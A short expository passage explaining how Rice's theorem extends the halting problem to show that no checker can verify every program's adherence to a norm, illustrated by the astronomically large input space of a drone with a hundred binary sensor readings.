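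A program that is guaranteed to respond in time may still respond badly. A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 extends the halting problem to questions about what programs do, and it implies that no checker can determine for every program whether it always obeys a given norm. If a program has a time limit and a finite number of possible inputs, one could in principle check it by running it on every input. But a drone that receives only a hundred yes-or-no readings from its sensors has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and checking them all at a billion tests per second would take about 40 trillion years.
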